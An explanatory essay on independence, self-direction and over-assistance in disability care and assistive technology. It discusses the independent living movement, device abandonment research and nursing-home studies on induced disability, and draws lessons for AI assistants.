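# Helping without taking over: what assistive technology for disabled people teaches about AI assistance

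## What does independence mean to disabled people?

Assistive technology is any product, together with the services around it, that helps a disabled person do something. Examples include white canes, wheelchairs, hearing aids, screen readers that speak the text on a computer screen, and AI programs that describe photographs to people who cannot see them. Disabled people had help from assistive technology, and from nurses, relatives, care workers and institutions, long before AI assistants existed. Many know from experience that help can take away their say over their own day. In response, they have developed services, laws and arguments, and engineers and psychologists have run experiments on the problem. This record is relevant to the AI systems that now write, book, buy and choose things for all kinds of people.

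The World Health Organization (WHO) defines assistive technology just as broadly. Its *Assistive technology* (2024) groups speech recognition and time-management software with wheelchairs and artificial limbs. WHO estimates that more than 2.5 billion people need at least one assistive product and expects 3.5 billion to need one by 2050 as populations age. Its *Improving access to Assistive Technology* gives similar figures and adds that many older people will need two or more products.

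These are estimates of need, and WHO gives no matching count of users. It does report that as few as 3% of those in need have their products in some low-income countries, compared with 90% in some high-income ones. WHO and UNICEF's *Global report on assistive technology*, the 2022 study behind the figures, puts the number who go without at nearly one billion, which by subtraction leaves perhaps 1.5 billion with some access. Spectacles are the product that most people need, according to Health Policy Watch's *One In Three People Globally Need Assistive Technologies; ‘Stunning Disparity’ In Access*, so the total includes many people who would never call themselves disabled. Wheelchairs give a better idea of the shortage. About 80 million people need one, and only 5% to 35% of them have it, depending on the country.

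On 2 September 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on access to assistive technology, by consensus. ATscale's *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on access to assistive technology* (2026) reports that Saima Saleem, a visually impaired Pakistani diplomat who uses assistive technology herself, drafted and negotiated the text. The resolution encourages states to adopt national strategies and lists of priority products, and to involve users and their organisations fully in policy. Pakistan's representative described the resolution's purpose as "dignity, choice and opportunity", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026) transcript of the meeting. The European Union joined the consensus but regretted that negotiators had removed references to WHO and weakened the wording on universal health coverage.

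The aid organisation Handicap International notes in *A United Nations resolution to change the lives of 2.5 billion people* that the resolution is not legally binding. The binding duties come from the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a 2006 treaty. UN DESA (2025), the UN's social affairs department, finds that five of the treaty's articles require states to provide assistive technology.

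Most of this concerns getting equipment to people. Whether people have a device tells us little about whether it helps them, since many stop using devices after getting them. The disabled people who gave the field its central idea cared less about equipment than about who was in charge.

### The movement for independent living

According to *The Movement for Independent Living and Disability Rights* (Hahn, 1999), the movement's usual origin story begins in the early 1970s, when disabled students at two American universities, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Illinois, would not accept life in a nursing home or hospital. The best known of them, Ed Roberts, was paralysed from the neck down and spent much of his time in an iron lung. Berkeley had housed him in the campus infirmary. Other disabled students joined him there, called themselves the Rolling Quads (short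 for quadriplegics, people paralysed in all four limbs), and started a support programme run by disabled people. In 1972 the group around Roberts founded the first Center for Independent Living, in the city of Berkeley.

The students worked out from their own lives what they would need to live in the town. They wanted a pool of people to help with getting up, dressing, toileting and meals, with emergency cover when a helper did not turn up. They also wanted help with claiming benefits and fast wheelchair repair, because a person with a broken wheelchair was little better off than a person confined to bed. The list did not include a cure or a course of exercises, and very little on it would have enabled anyone to do more with their own hands.

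Similar centres opened across the United States and later in other countries, including Japan, and British disabled people's organisations set up a national centre in 1989. ILRU (2005), a training organisation for the American centres, credits the researcher Gerben DeJong with setting out the shift from a medical model to an independent living model in 1979, after the first centres had opened. In the medical model a professional decides what the problem is and what should happen next, while in the independent living model disabled people define their own needs and take responsibility for meeting them. The movement also drew on the consumer campaigns of Ralph Nader's time, and ILRU regards consumers' control over their choices and options as perhaps its most fundamental idea.

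The movement's main claim is that independence means people control their own decisions, whether or not they need help to carry them out. Adolf Ratzka, who brought the idea to Sweden, explained that its supporters wanted the same choices and control that their non-disabled brothers, sisters and neighbours took for granted, and did not want to do everything themselves or live in isolation. On Musings of an Aspie (2015), an autistic writer makes the same point and adds that many disabled people, especially those with developmental disabilities, are pushed towards the opposite standard, under which people must manage alone to count as adults.

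The claim has since become the official reading of the treaty. In a 2017 General Comment, the United Nations committee that monitors the Convention defined independent living as disabled people having the means to "exercise choice and control over their lives", including their daily routine, habits, clothing and hygiene. Yet researchers have consistently documented misinterpretations of independent living, according to *Family perspectives on independent living for adults with cerebral palsy*, a paper published in March 2026.

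The independence the disability movement wants is self-direction, which means that disabled people decide what is done, when, how and by whom, whether or not they do it themselves.

### Deciding and carrying out

A woman with a spinal cord injury might need two hours to dress herself. A personal assistant (a worker she recruits, instructs and can dismiss) might dress her in fifteen minutes. These figures are invented, but the situation is common. People who measure independence by what someone does unaided will prefer that she dress herself. That takes her an extra hour and three quarters every day, or almost nine hours over a working week, and she starts her job tired, if she can keep a job on those terms.

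The movement would call the fifteen-minute morning the more independent one, on a condition. She has to be the one who decides when to get up, what to wear and who comes into her bedroom. If on a Sunday she prefers to spend two hours doing it herself, that is her decision too. There are four possible mornings:

| | She dresses herself | Someone else dresses her |
|---|---|---|
| **She decides** | She feels like doing it today. Two hours. | She tells her assistant what she wants. Fifteen minutes. |
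| **Others decide** | Staff make her do it because they think it is good for her. Two hours. | Staff dress her at the hour, and in the clothes, that suit the ward. Fifteen minutes. |

The times are the same down each column, so timing a morning doesn't show whether the disabled person or other people direct it. Watching only whose hands are on the buttons doesn't show this either.

Gordon Palmer wrote *A Day in the Life of a Working Quad* 35 years after his spinal cord injury. His assistant, Dave, arrives at six on weekdays and has been getting him up for twelve years. Palmer's days are long, "but that's the way I like it", he writes. He also worries about the day when Dave can no longer do the work.

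Controlling their own help takes disabled people time and skill, and it exposes them to risks that an agency or a hospital would otherwise carry. *Attending to America*, a survey of American programmes that paid for workers to help disabled people (then usually known as attendants), judged the programmes against a standard under which the user manages the worker and no medical supervision is required. This makes the user an employer. In *Three May Be a Crowd, but There's No Choice*, published in the Los Angeles Times, a quadriplegic man wrote that he had interviewed thousands of applicants and hired nearly 125. Some had left him alone, lied to him or robbed him. California paid his attendants the minimum wage for nine hours a day, and he could add little to it.

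The cases in the bottom half of the table are easiest to see where staff mean well. *The group home as moral laboratory* draws on research in Dutch homes for people with intellectual disabilities in 2017 and 2018. A support worker took a resident, Erdem, to buy forks and told him to choose. He picked some, but she settled on a larger size. He said he wanted two, and said so again when she suggested four in case of visitors. She hesitated and bought four. In the same research, another worker agreed that having one's own plates and cutlery was part of being independent. Erdem did much of the task himself, but the support worker decided which forks to buy and how many. This is over-assistance, which means doing for people what they can do, or wish to do or decide, themselves.

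The example of the forks also shows a difficulty with the distinction, because whoever carries out a task makes most of the dozens of small decisions it involves. The woman's assistant decides which sleeve goes on first, and the woman would find it exhausting to be asked. Self-direction therefore has to mean that she chooses which decisions to hand over and can take one back when it starts to matter, as the number of forks evidently mattered to Erdem.

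### The dignity of risk

People who make their own decisions will make some bad ones. Robert Perske, who directed an association for children with intellectual disabilities in Omaha, Nebraska, gave the argument for letting them do so a lasting name, "the dignity of risk". Perske (1972), in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (the title uses the clinical term of the day), described a study tour of Denmark and Sweden. Youth clubs in Stockholm gave full membership only to disabled people who had learned to find their own way to the clubroom in the city centre. Club leaders would take a group to an unfamiliar district and leave its members to get home alone. In a workshop in Örebro, a young man with Down's syndrome operated an industrial punch press that could have destroyed his hand. In the same district, a foreman taught deaf lathe workers to watch for breakages they could not hear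 coming.

Perske thought that overprotection kept people from developing and lowered them in the eyes of everyone else. His example of the second harm comes from an institution where a ten-year-old boy had wandered off into freezing woods. Two teenage residents asked to join the search, had to wait while a staff member sought approval, and then found the boy. The staff could have called on 75 other teenagers who lived there. Perske concluded that "there can be a dehumanizing indignity in safety".

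His evidence is what he saw on a tour. He gives no injury figures, and he asks only for a "fair and prudent share" of risk. In several of his cases, the staff choose the risk. Leaders on a day out arranged to be "called away" so that the members would have to cope, as hidden training. The training may have worked, but a professional was still deciding what was good for somebody else. The independent living version of the idea goes further, because the disabled person decides whether to take the risk.

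In Health Care Organizational Ethics' *Dignity of Risk* (2011), a psychiatrist who admires Perske describes when he would support a patient's risky choice. He would often help a patient try living without medication if the patient understood the danger of relapse, earlier attempts had not failed, and a relapse would threaten nobody else. He was much more cautious when the danger fell on people who had not agreed to it, or when he doubted that the patient was making a real decision. For example, a hospital patient who pulls out a drip may be refusing treatment or may be reacting to an itch. He was also troubled by patients whose refusals led to five or ten avoidable hospital stays at other people's expense. A reader who chaired two ethics committees replied that no one would be asking whether to allow these people their choices if they had not been "in the system".

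The reader has a point, which narrows the psychiatrist's exceptions but doesn't remove them. Danger to others and real doubt about competence are reasons to intervene in anyone's life, but a helper has no such reason just because a competent adult's choice looks unwise or slow.

### Whose decision counts in law

Two articles of the Convention turn these ideas into duties. Article 19 covers where and how people live, and e-Include's *Article 19 CRPD* breaks it into three obligations: disabled people must have the opportunity to choose where and with whom they live; they must have access to the support services, at home and in the community, that prevent isolation; and services for everybody must be open to them on equal terms. The treaty names personal assistance among the support services. The United Nations committee traces the whole idea to disabled people who took control of their lives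 by creating such support themselves.

Article 12 covers legal capacity, which is the standing to make decisions that the law will recognise, such as signing a lease, refusing an operation or spending one's own money. Under the article, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others "in all aspects of life", and states must give them access to the support they need to use it. The traditional arrangement is guardianship, in which a court appoints someone to decide where a person lives, how their money is spent and what treatment they receive. The alternative is supported decision-making, in which the person decides with help from people they trust. If a man with an intellectual disability wanted to move house, a guardian would compare the flats and choose one. With supported decision-making, he might ask a sister and a friend to visit the flats with him, explain the lease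 in words he can follow and talk through what might go wrong. He would then choose the flat himself, and his signature on the lease would be legally valid.

Here the helper is supporting the person's decision-making itself, which makes it easier to steer them without meaning to. *How does it feel to be helped using minimal cognitive assistance*, a 2026 study of people with traumatic brain injuries, suggests how a helper can avoid that. The helpers began by giving people time and asking open questions, and gave direct instructions only when someone was stuck. Most participants liked this. One participant, Mary, said she had needed some help, "but basically, I managed on my own". She was equally glad of plain instructions about melted butter, because she had no idea what to do. Participants valued the order in which help came. These are reports of how the help felt, so they cannot show whether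 anyone made better decisions.

Governments disagree about how far Article 12 reaches. When Canada ratified the Convention, it declared that it understands the article to still allow others to decide for a person in appropriate circumstances. The hard cases involve people whose wishes nobody can determine, so even a committed supporter has to guess.

### The objection from interdependence

Some allies of disabled people think that independence is the wrong ideal. They point out that everyone depends on others, and they object to holding disabled people to a standard of self-sufficiency that nobody meets. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has argued that theories of justice that treat citizens as self-sufficient adults leave out both the people who need care and the people who give it. In 2018 Cynthia Bennett, Erin Brady and Stacy Branham brought the idea of interdependence into research on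 assistive technology. They argued that designers who think only of independence overlook how people help one another, including the help that disabled people give.

The objection succeeds against self-sufficiency, but the movement gave up self-sufficiency at the start. The movement replies that a person can depend on others for almost every physical act and still direct their own life. Musings of an Aspie defines independence as control over one's choices, "regardless of the amount of support" needed.

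People can depend heavily on others' help and still direct their own lives. *Independent living with Duchenne muscular dystrophy and home mechanical ventilation* reports interviews with 21 Japanese men who have a disease that progressively destroys the muscles. All of them had spent years in a sanatorium and then moved out. They received an average of 12.8 hours of help a day. Nineteen had help from family and fifteen from unpaid volunteers. Twelve worked at independent living centres and four more were activists. All of them said they were content, despite the difficulties, and the researchers chose "self-reliant independency" as the core theme of the interviews. The study included only men who had managed to leave, so it doesn't show how many others tried and failed, or would have preferred to stay.

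The reply answers only part of the objection. When help comes from a person, whoever controls the help also controls that person's working day, and the attendants on California's minimum wage had interests too. Some people with profound cognitive disabilities may also never give a recognisable instruction. Their self-direction depends on other people carefully noticing what they like and dislike, and a theory built on choice has less to offer them than Kittay's does.

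### Help designed for speed

For most of this history, the devices did not decide much. A wheelchair went where its user pushed it, and disabled people struggled with families, doctors and staff over who made decisions. An AI system can both make a decision and carry it out, such as choosing the forks and ordering them. The conflict a disabled person had with the support worker in the shop can now arise when anyone, disabled or not, uses an AI product.

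People who build such products usually aim for efficiency-maximizing assistance, which is help designed to finish the task with the least time, effort or error, whoever makes the decisions. By that measure, the two fifteen-minute mornings in the table are equally good. The woman hired her assistant largely to save time, and on most mornings she can have both speed and control. The two aims conflict when stopping to ask her takes time, when her own choice is slower or riskier than a machine's, or when the machine can usually predict what she wants. Trials of care that users direct themselves give some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of control. For AI, the question is which kinds of help keep the user in the top row of the table, and when quick help is better.

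## Why do people stop using assistive devices?

A device is abandoned when its user stops using it, for any reason. Researchers have measured abandonment since the 1980s, mainly because unused equipment wastes money and leaves people without help that somebody thought they needed. Abandonment rates could also reflect how much control users had over the choice of device. Some evidence suggests that people tend to give up devices that others chose for them. But people stop using devices for many other reasons, some of them good, and some people keep using devices they would rather do without.

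### The 1993 survey

The standard figures come from *Predictors of assistive technology abandonment* (Phillips and Zhao, 1993), which surveyed 227 adults with various disabilities about how they chose and obtained their devices, how well the devices worked and whether they still used them. The respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of their devices. They abandoned mobility aids more often than other kinds. Abandonment was most common in the first year and after five years of use.

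Phillips and Zhao found four factors with a significant relationship to abandonment. People were more likely to have stopped using a device if:

- nobody had considered their opinion when selecting it;
- they had got it easily;
- it performed poorly;
- their needs or priorities had changed.

Of the four reasons, only neglect of the user's opinion is directly about control, and it may not be the most important. Petrie, Carmien and Lewis (2018) report in *Assistive Technology Abandonment* that changed needs had the strongest association with abandonment in the survey. Hoffman and Ault's *A Retrospective Study of the Use and Abandonment of Assistive Devices* followed up 15 devices that engineering students had designed for children and young adults, and found that people gave them up for much the same reasons.

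A likely reason people more often abandon devices that were easy to get is that someone who picks up a walking frame without any effort has not yet found out whether it suits them, while someone who spends months arguing for funding already knows they want it. If so, a health service could reduce its abandonment rate by making devices harder to get, but that would be a bad idea when so many people already go without the products they need.

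The survey can't show that ignoring people's opinions caused them to stop using their devices, because respondents were looking back, and someone who came to hate a wheelchair may be more likely to remember that nobody listened. Following people over time gives better evidence. *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke* (Ro, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed hospital patients whose occupational therapists had recommended grab rails or aids for bathing, toileting and dressing. Patients who had been given a choice were much more likely to use the aids after going home. However, choice did not remain in the final statistical model, in which use depended on what patients thought of the device, whether they felt anxious and whether they could remember their training. Choice may still matter indirectly, if people think better of a device they picked themselves.

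### Why the rates differ so much

Researchers generally agree that users abandon about 30% of devices within a year of receiving them, and they treat 30% as the line between a low rate and a high one, according to Atlas of Science's *How much does abandonment of assistive technology cost Italy’s national health service?* Several measured rates are lower. In a survey of 749 users of the Italian health service, cited by Ro and colleagues, 17.9% had abandoned their device within seven months, and two-fifths of those who had abandoned it had never used it. For magnifiers and filters from a low-vision clinic, the rate was 17% at three months, though older studies of optical aids found rates from 17% to 50%.

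Whether people stop using a device depends on both the kind of device and the kind of user. For *Assistive Technology Use and Abandonment among College Students with Disabilities*, Riemer-Reiss and Wacker interviewed 53 American students who had abandoned a total of 51 devices. Sixteen of these were mobility aids and none were hearing devices, though very few of the students used hearing devices. Only a fifth of the students the researchers could contact by post took part.

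The definition matters at least as much, and hearing aids are the best example. Fuentes-López, Galaz-Mella and colleagues (2024), in *Association between the home-to-healthcare center distance and hearing aid abandonment*, studied 455 older people in Chile who had received hearing aids through the public health system. Interviewers visited them at home and asked how often they used the aids. Eighty-one people, or 18%, said never, and the researchers counted only these as having abandoned their aids. Adding up the other answers gives very different rates for the same people:

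| Who counts as having abandoned a hearing aid | Share |
|---|---|
| People who never use it | 18% |
| People who never or almost never use it | 26% |
| People who use it on fewer than five days a week | 40% |
| People who do not use it every day | 49% |

None of these definitions is wrong. A person who wears a hearing aid only to Sunday family lunches may be getting exactly what they want from it.

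Estimates of how many people reject or stop using hearing aids vary widely. In *Factors Impacting the Use or Rejection of Hearing Aids*, Marcos-Alonso, Almeida-Ayerve and colleagues (2023) pooled 21 studies with 12,696 people and found that 62% used their hearing aids and 38% did not. But the studies differed far more than chance would explain, so the 38% averages very different results, and it includes people who returned their aids. Marcos-Alonso and colleagues say that rejection is typically between 20% and 30%, but can reach 40% if researchers also count people who wear their aids for only a few hours a day. They cite two British estimates, of 10% and 18%. An earlier Chilean study, *Effects of auditory and socio-demographic variables on discontinuation of hearing aid use*, followed 355 people for up to 30 months, by which time 21.7% had stopped.

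Many papers give a much higher figure for hearing aids, 78%. Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo (2026), in *From abandonment to adoption*, present it as a current rate and cite the 2005 edition of *Living in the State of Stuck*, a book by the American psychologist Marcia Scherer. *Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices and Other Technologies* also gives "up to 78%", as do Petrie and colleagues, who cite the 1996 edition of Scherer's book and a 1999 conference paper by Martin and McCormack. The figure is therefore at least 27 years old. It is also a maximum ("up to"), and neither Petrie and colleagues nor Barak Ventura and colleagues say how many people it covers or what counted as abandonment. It is well above the range of 1% to 57% in the earlier studies that Fuentes-López and colleagues cite. For these reasons, it should not be quoted as the rate at which people give up hearing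 aids.

The Chilean participants who never used their aids mostly complained about how the aids worked. More than two-fifths said noisy situations bothered them, and about a quarter said the aid did little for them. Similar numbers found it uncomfortable or hard to handle. None of the listed answers covered who had chosen the aid, so anyone who stopped because they hadn't been consulted would have had to say so under "other". Surveys like this are likely to miss problems of control.

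They can also miss the practical work of maintaining a device. Fuentes-López and colleagues estimate that each doubling of the distance between a person's home and the follow-up centre raised the risk of abandonment by 35%, and they suspect that people who lived further away had trouble getting batteries and repairs. The estimate depends on the statistical adjustments, since in the unadjusted data people who had stopped using their devices lived hardly any further away than people who had not.

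### When people no longer need the device

Some people stop because they have recovered. In a study published in October 2026, Ro and colleagues interviewed ten South Korean adults who had been disabled by strokes an average of about 14 years earlier. Each participant went through every device they could remember using, in hospital and afterwards, often with a family carer's help. On average, they had used eleven types of device.

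Most of the devices the participants had given up came from their time in hospital. All nine people who had used a standing frame had stopped, as had all five who had used a walker and eight of the ten who had used a manual wheelchair. The only reason they gave for giving up walkers was that they had got better. For standing frames and wheelchairs, they also mentioned cost, bulk and replacement by something else, and one person still needed the device. Four of the six people with ankle braces had stopped wearing them, chiefly because the affected leg kept changing and the brace no longer fitted.

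Most surveys use one word for stopping use of a device, but Ro and colleagues call it "discontinuation" when someone no longer needs the device and "abandonment" when the device does not suit the user or their surroundings. In their own interviews, they could not always tell which had happened. They rightly say that their results cannot support conclusions about policy, because they interviewed only ten people, who were recalling events from one or two decades ago. They suggest testing whether renting out devices would suit stroke patients better than the Korean system, which mostly funds ownership for a fixed period.

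The distinction is useful well beyond strokes. Petrie and colleagues describe a "good" kind of abandonment, in which people stop using a device because they no longer need it or have found something better. For example, blind people used to buy separate gadgets that announced the colour of their clothes, and many now use a phone app instead. These people have all abandoned an assistive device under the definition that Barak Ventura and colleagues adopt, because it includes replacing a device with a different type.

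People's survey answers do not always make clear why they don't use a device. In South Korea, about 41% of people who did not use a device the state had given them said it was "not suitable" for them. That answer could mean that a professional chose the wrong device, that the person's body changed afterwards, or that the person had said from the start that they didn't want it.

### Matching the person and the technology

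If many devices fail because they suit the person badly, an obvious remedy is to learn more about the person first, and Scherer designed the Matching Person and Technology model to do this. *Minor Resistance* (Hsueh, Van Dusen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of two frameworks that dominate research on whether people take up assistive technology. The other, the Technology Acceptance Model, focuses on whether people find a technology useful and easy to use. Scherer's model also considers their needs, values and social lives, and explains abandonment as a mismatch between these and the device.

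In practice, the model is a set of questionnaires. The main one is the Assistive Technology Device Predisposition Assessment, which Jiménez Arberas, Pousada García and Ordoñez Fernández (2026), in *Predisposition to the Use/Non-Use of Mobility Aids in People with Neurological Impairment*, describe in detail. It has 66 items in four parts, and people took between 25 minutes and an hour to complete it:

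- **Abilities.** The person rates nine of their current abilities, such as sight and hearing.
- **Priorities.** They consider twelve areas of life, including personal care, comfort and the freedom to go where they want, and say where they most want things to improve.
- **Character and circumstances.** They respond to 33 statements about themselves, such as whether they often feel frustrated and whether other people accept them.
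- **The device.** They judge a particular device on twelve points. These include whether it will benefit them, whether it fits their habits, whether they have the stamina and support to use it, and whether they would feel self-conscious using it with family, with friends, at work or in public.

Suppose a man can walk slowly with a frame or travel quickly in a powered wheelchair. A therapist who wants him to keep his legs strong might recommend the frame. But if asked, he might say that he most wants to get to his friend's house and back without being exhausted, and that he doesn't mind being seen in a wheelchair. The therapist would then have a good reason to recommend the wheelchair.

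It is less clear that the questionnaire can predict who will stop. Jiménez Arberas and colleagues gave it to 80 people in Spain who had neurological conditions and already owned mobility aids. Fourteen had stopped or interrupted their use of the aids. Three answers correlated with stopping: wanting to go to school or work, often feeling frustrated or overwhelmed, and often feeling angry. With 66 items, chance would produce about three such correlations. When the researchers compared the two groups directly, they found no significant difference on any item, though fourteen people are too few to rule out a real one. Everyone already had a device, so the study did not test whether using the questionnaire beforehand leads to better choices.

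Even a perfect questionnaire would not put the user in charge, because a professional can collect all 66 answers and still make the decision, with the user's preferences as one more piece of information. Preferences also change, so someone who freely chose a device at 40 may have good reasons to want a different one at 46. Petrie and colleagues quote Scherer and Jan Galvin's 1996 argument that it is a myth that a person's requirements need assessing "just once". That argument fits the late rise in abandonment that Phillips and Zhao found.

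### Refusing help and being made to use it

Hsueh and colleagues object to treating use as a sign that a device fits and non-use as a sign that it doesn't. This assumes that using the device is desirable and that people choose freely. They argue that people with little money or influence often have other reasons for using a device or not.

The evidence comes from eight months of fieldwork in 2024 at Open Doors for Multicultural Families, a Seattle charity that lends out assistive devices and helps families deal with schools, hospitals and insurers. Most of the families are immigrants, refugees or people of colour, and about nine in ten have low incomes. The lead researcher worked there as an intern for five to ten hours a week and observed 12 consultations about devices. The team also did 22 interviews, 13 of them with families.

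One mother described her 22-year-old son, who is autistic and does not speak. He communicates at home with gestures, picture cards and simple signs, and finds a tablet slow because he has to search for each icon. He uses the tablet with teachers and other students because they do not understand his gestures. His mother would have preferred the school to provide a sign language interpreter. The tablet mainly helps his teachers, though a survey might count him as a successful user of a communication device. Hsueh and colleagues also cite earlier research in which circumstances forced people to switch to technology they could barely use.

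Other families limited their use of devices or went without them because of money. One mother thought her three-year-old's school tablet worked very well, but she let him use it at home only while she watched, because she was afraid of having to pay if he bit it. A single parent decided not to borrow a weighted vest in case she forgot to return it and had to pay. A third mother went without corrective shoes costing about $80 because she needed the money for food.

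Some parents quietly went against professional advice. One speech therapist had stopped using a communication device with a nine-year-old girl with Down's syndrome and was working only on speech. The girl's mother had seen her improve with the device and did not want to confront the therapist, so she borrowed one to use at home. Another parent, a father who had waited months for an approved device for his son, adapted a games controller so that the boy could exercise his fingers in the meantime.

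Hsueh and colleagues call these tactics "minor resistance", meaning small, often improvised ways of keeping some control when dealing with institutions. They want designers to "lower the cost of choice" and worry less about increasing use.

This is a convincing argument against judging devices by their abandonment rates, but the term "resistance" covers too much. The young man who keeps his gestures at home prefers to communicate that way, and would probably do so even if tablets were free and indestructible. The mother who feared the bill wanted the tablet, and said she would be more relaxed if she had bought it herself. A promise not to charge for damage would have changed what she did. The mother who could not afford the shoes was weighing her options sensibly, but she needed more money, and calling her choice resistance makes it sound better than it was.

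It is also unclear whether these were the children's choices or their parents'. The researchers spoke to parents in every family interview, and children were present at only two, where they answered simple yes-or-no questions. A parent who refuses a device is exercising the family's control over a school or an insurer, but it is usually impossible to tell from this study whether the child would want the same thing.

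Abandonment figures leave out people who never received the device they asked for. In the fieldwork, a case manager tried repeatedly to get funding for a $250 spinning seat that helps some autistic children calm down, but was refused because it looked like a toy. A programme that funds only a narrow range of equipment might therefore have a low abandonment rate and still ignore most of what people ask for.

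### What is known about AI tools

There is very little evidence on how often disabled people abandon AI tools. In their January 2026 review, Barak Ventura and colleagues look at technology for blind people and people with low vision, who now have phone apps that describe photographs, read documents aloud and guide them along streets. They call many claims about abandonment in this area "inferential" and say researchers still need to test them.

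The paper itself shows why that caution is necessary. It mentions anecdotal evidence that people may abandon digital apps at rates similar to those for hearing aids, or higher. But the works it cites for this cover the popularity of apps in general and apps for mental health and healthy living, not AI tools for disabled people, and the hearing aid rate it uses for comparison is the doubtful 78%. It also reports that 87% of blind people and people with low vision are interested in AI assistants, which is evidence of demand but not of continued use.

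The predicted reasons for people to stop using AI tools are plausible. Companies release many of these tools without any training, some need a constant internet connection, and some make mistakes with unfamiliar objects or in poor light. No one can reasonably manage dozens of separate apps. These problems closely resemble those with older devices, and it would be surprising if they had no effect.

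Makers can also withdraw an AI product, which they can't do with a cane. Microsoft discontinued Soundscape, an app that used sound to help blind people find their way, despite strong support from its users. Toyota spent nearly $300 million on a wearable device for blind people and cancelled it before release. In a usage log, someone whose app was discontinued would look the same as someone who chose to stop using it.

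Barak Ventura and colleagues propose that developers measure retention, the share of people still using a tool after 30, 90 and 365 days, alongside errors, training time, satisfaction and quality of life. This would improve on the current lack of data. A sharp fall in the first month would be a good reason to talk to the people who stopped using the tool.

Retention would be a poor target, however. By this measure, a walker that a stroke patient no longer needs after two months has failed, while the tablet that the young man in Seattle has to use at school is a success. A company could also raise retention by making a product hard to leave, for example by storing people's settings and contacts where no other app can read them. Barak Ventura and colleagues suggest that AI could monitor how people use a device and offer personal support to keep them engaged. Some people would welcome a reminder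 of a feature they had forgotten, but a system designed to bring people back would work against the decision of those who stopped on purpose.

### What abandonment can show about control

A high rate of abandonment is a good reason to check how people got their devices, because being ignored when the device is chosen is one of the known predictors of stopping. But the rate alone doesn't show that anyone was ignored, since it could also come from recovery, uncomfortable earpieces or a shortage of batteries. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to ask people who stopped what would have made them continue. If the answer is a different device, the problem lies in selection. If it is a promise of free repairs, the problem lies in the terms of the loan. If nothing would have changed their minds, there may be no problem.

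A low abandonment rate is even harder to interpret, because people keep using devices when they have no alternative. We need to know whether they could stop without losing something they need, such as a place at school or a job. Disabled people who employ personal assistants have this freedom, since they can dismiss an assistant and hire another. A person who can't stop using a device is in a similar position to one who can't dismiss their carer, however well the device works.

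People who could stop using a device at any time may still have given up more control than they realise. They may keep it because it saves them an hour a day, but it may do so by making decisions they used to make. Usage figures would suggest that they are satisfied. Finding out who makes the decisions requires observing people as they use the device.

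## Does too much help make people less able?

In the 1970s researchers began to watch nursing home staff at work, and some suspected that the care itself caused part of the residents' frailty. If staff washed and dressed residents who could manage alone, and made decisions for them, the residents would get no practice and might lose abilities they had when they arrived. The physician Jerry Avorn and the psychologist Ellen Langer called this "induced disability".

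Losing an ability is different from losing control. A woman who tells her personal assistant to dress her may slowly get worse at fastening buttons but still direct her whole morning. Too much help can cause either loss, and the early experiments often didn't distinguish between them.

### Carers who take over

Avorn and Langer tested this most directly in *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients* (1982). They randomly divided 72 residents into three groups and gave them a simple jigsaw puzzle. In the practice sessions, one group got help placing the pieces, another got only spoken encouragement, and the third got neither. When the residents later worked on a puzzle unaided, those who had been helped did worse than those who had only been encouraged.

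The random allocation makes this good evidence that help can lower performance. The helped residents probably did worse because they had less practice and may have concluded from being helped that they were not up to the task. But the experiment was short and the task, a jigsaw, was unimportant, so it can't show whether years of help with washing and dressing make people less able.

*The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976) describes a more famous experiment, on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. In a talk to fourth-floor residents, the home's administrator stressed their responsibility for themselves, and they could make choices and look after a plant. In a talk to second-floor residents, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for them, and nurses watered the plants. Langer and Rodin reported that the fourth-floor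 residents became more alert and active and had a greater sense of well-being than those on the second floor.

Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 residents in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second. Textbooks still repeat this result, often without the correction that Rodin and Langer published in 1978. The test statistic should have been about 1.7, not 3.14. In a discussion among psychology teachers that McKelvie (2014) forwarded, Christopher Green calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

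Hall's conclusion in *Hotels and houseplants* that there was no true effect on deaths goes too far. The odds of dying were 2.4 times higher on the second floor, but the counts are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds to nearly seven times higher. With so few deaths, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit or produced a false one.

A better objection, from Hall, is that the researchers randomised floors, not people, so any other difference between the two floors could explain the results. Residents on an upper floor might be fitter, for example, or have better staff. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the researchers chose these floors because their residents were similar, which helps, but with one floor per condition nobody can rule out other differences. The database also records answers to its happiness question from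 only 45 people, about half of those who took part. McKelvie defends the remaining analyses as respectable and points out that deaths were a small part of the results. Even so, the experiment combined a talk, some choices and a plant, so it can't show which of them mattered.

Giving people control temporarily may also harm them when it ends. Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home, and residents who could control or predict the visits did better at first. In *Long-term effects of control and predictability-enhancing interventions* (1978), Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported that these residents declined after the visits stopped, while the others did not. The study was small, but it is a reason for caution in trials that give people control only temporarily.

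The psychologist Margret Baltes spent years observing what carers do on an ordinary morning, which neither experiment recorded. For *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care* (1980), Barton, Baltes and Orzech observed 36 residents and 17 staff over 23 days and noted 1,428 actions in order. Residents mostly acted independently, but the most common staff behaviour was supporting dependence. When a resident acted independently, staff were more likely to respond by supporting dependence than independence. When a resident acted dependently, staff usually supported that too. If a woman began to button her cardigan, for example, someone else would often finish it, and she would get help and company if she waited.

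Baltes later described this as two scripts that staff follow, one that supports dependence and another that ignores independence. She also noticed that dependence could benefit residents. In a home where staff have little time to talk, needing help with a cardigan may be the surest way to get five minutes of attention. Some older people also hand over one task to save their energy for another they care about more.

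The observations show what staff encourage, but they don't show that residents lost abilities as a result. Residents continued to do things for themselves most of the time, even though staff rarely rewarded it. Barton and colleagues inferred that something other than staff behaviour, perhaps the residents' own satisfaction, led them to continue.

### Teaching carers to hold back

If carers cause some disability by taking over, residents should do better when carers stop doing so. Researchers have tested this many times, usually through approaches called "function-focused care" and "reablement", in which staff encourage people to do as much of their own washing, dressing, cooking or walking as they can.

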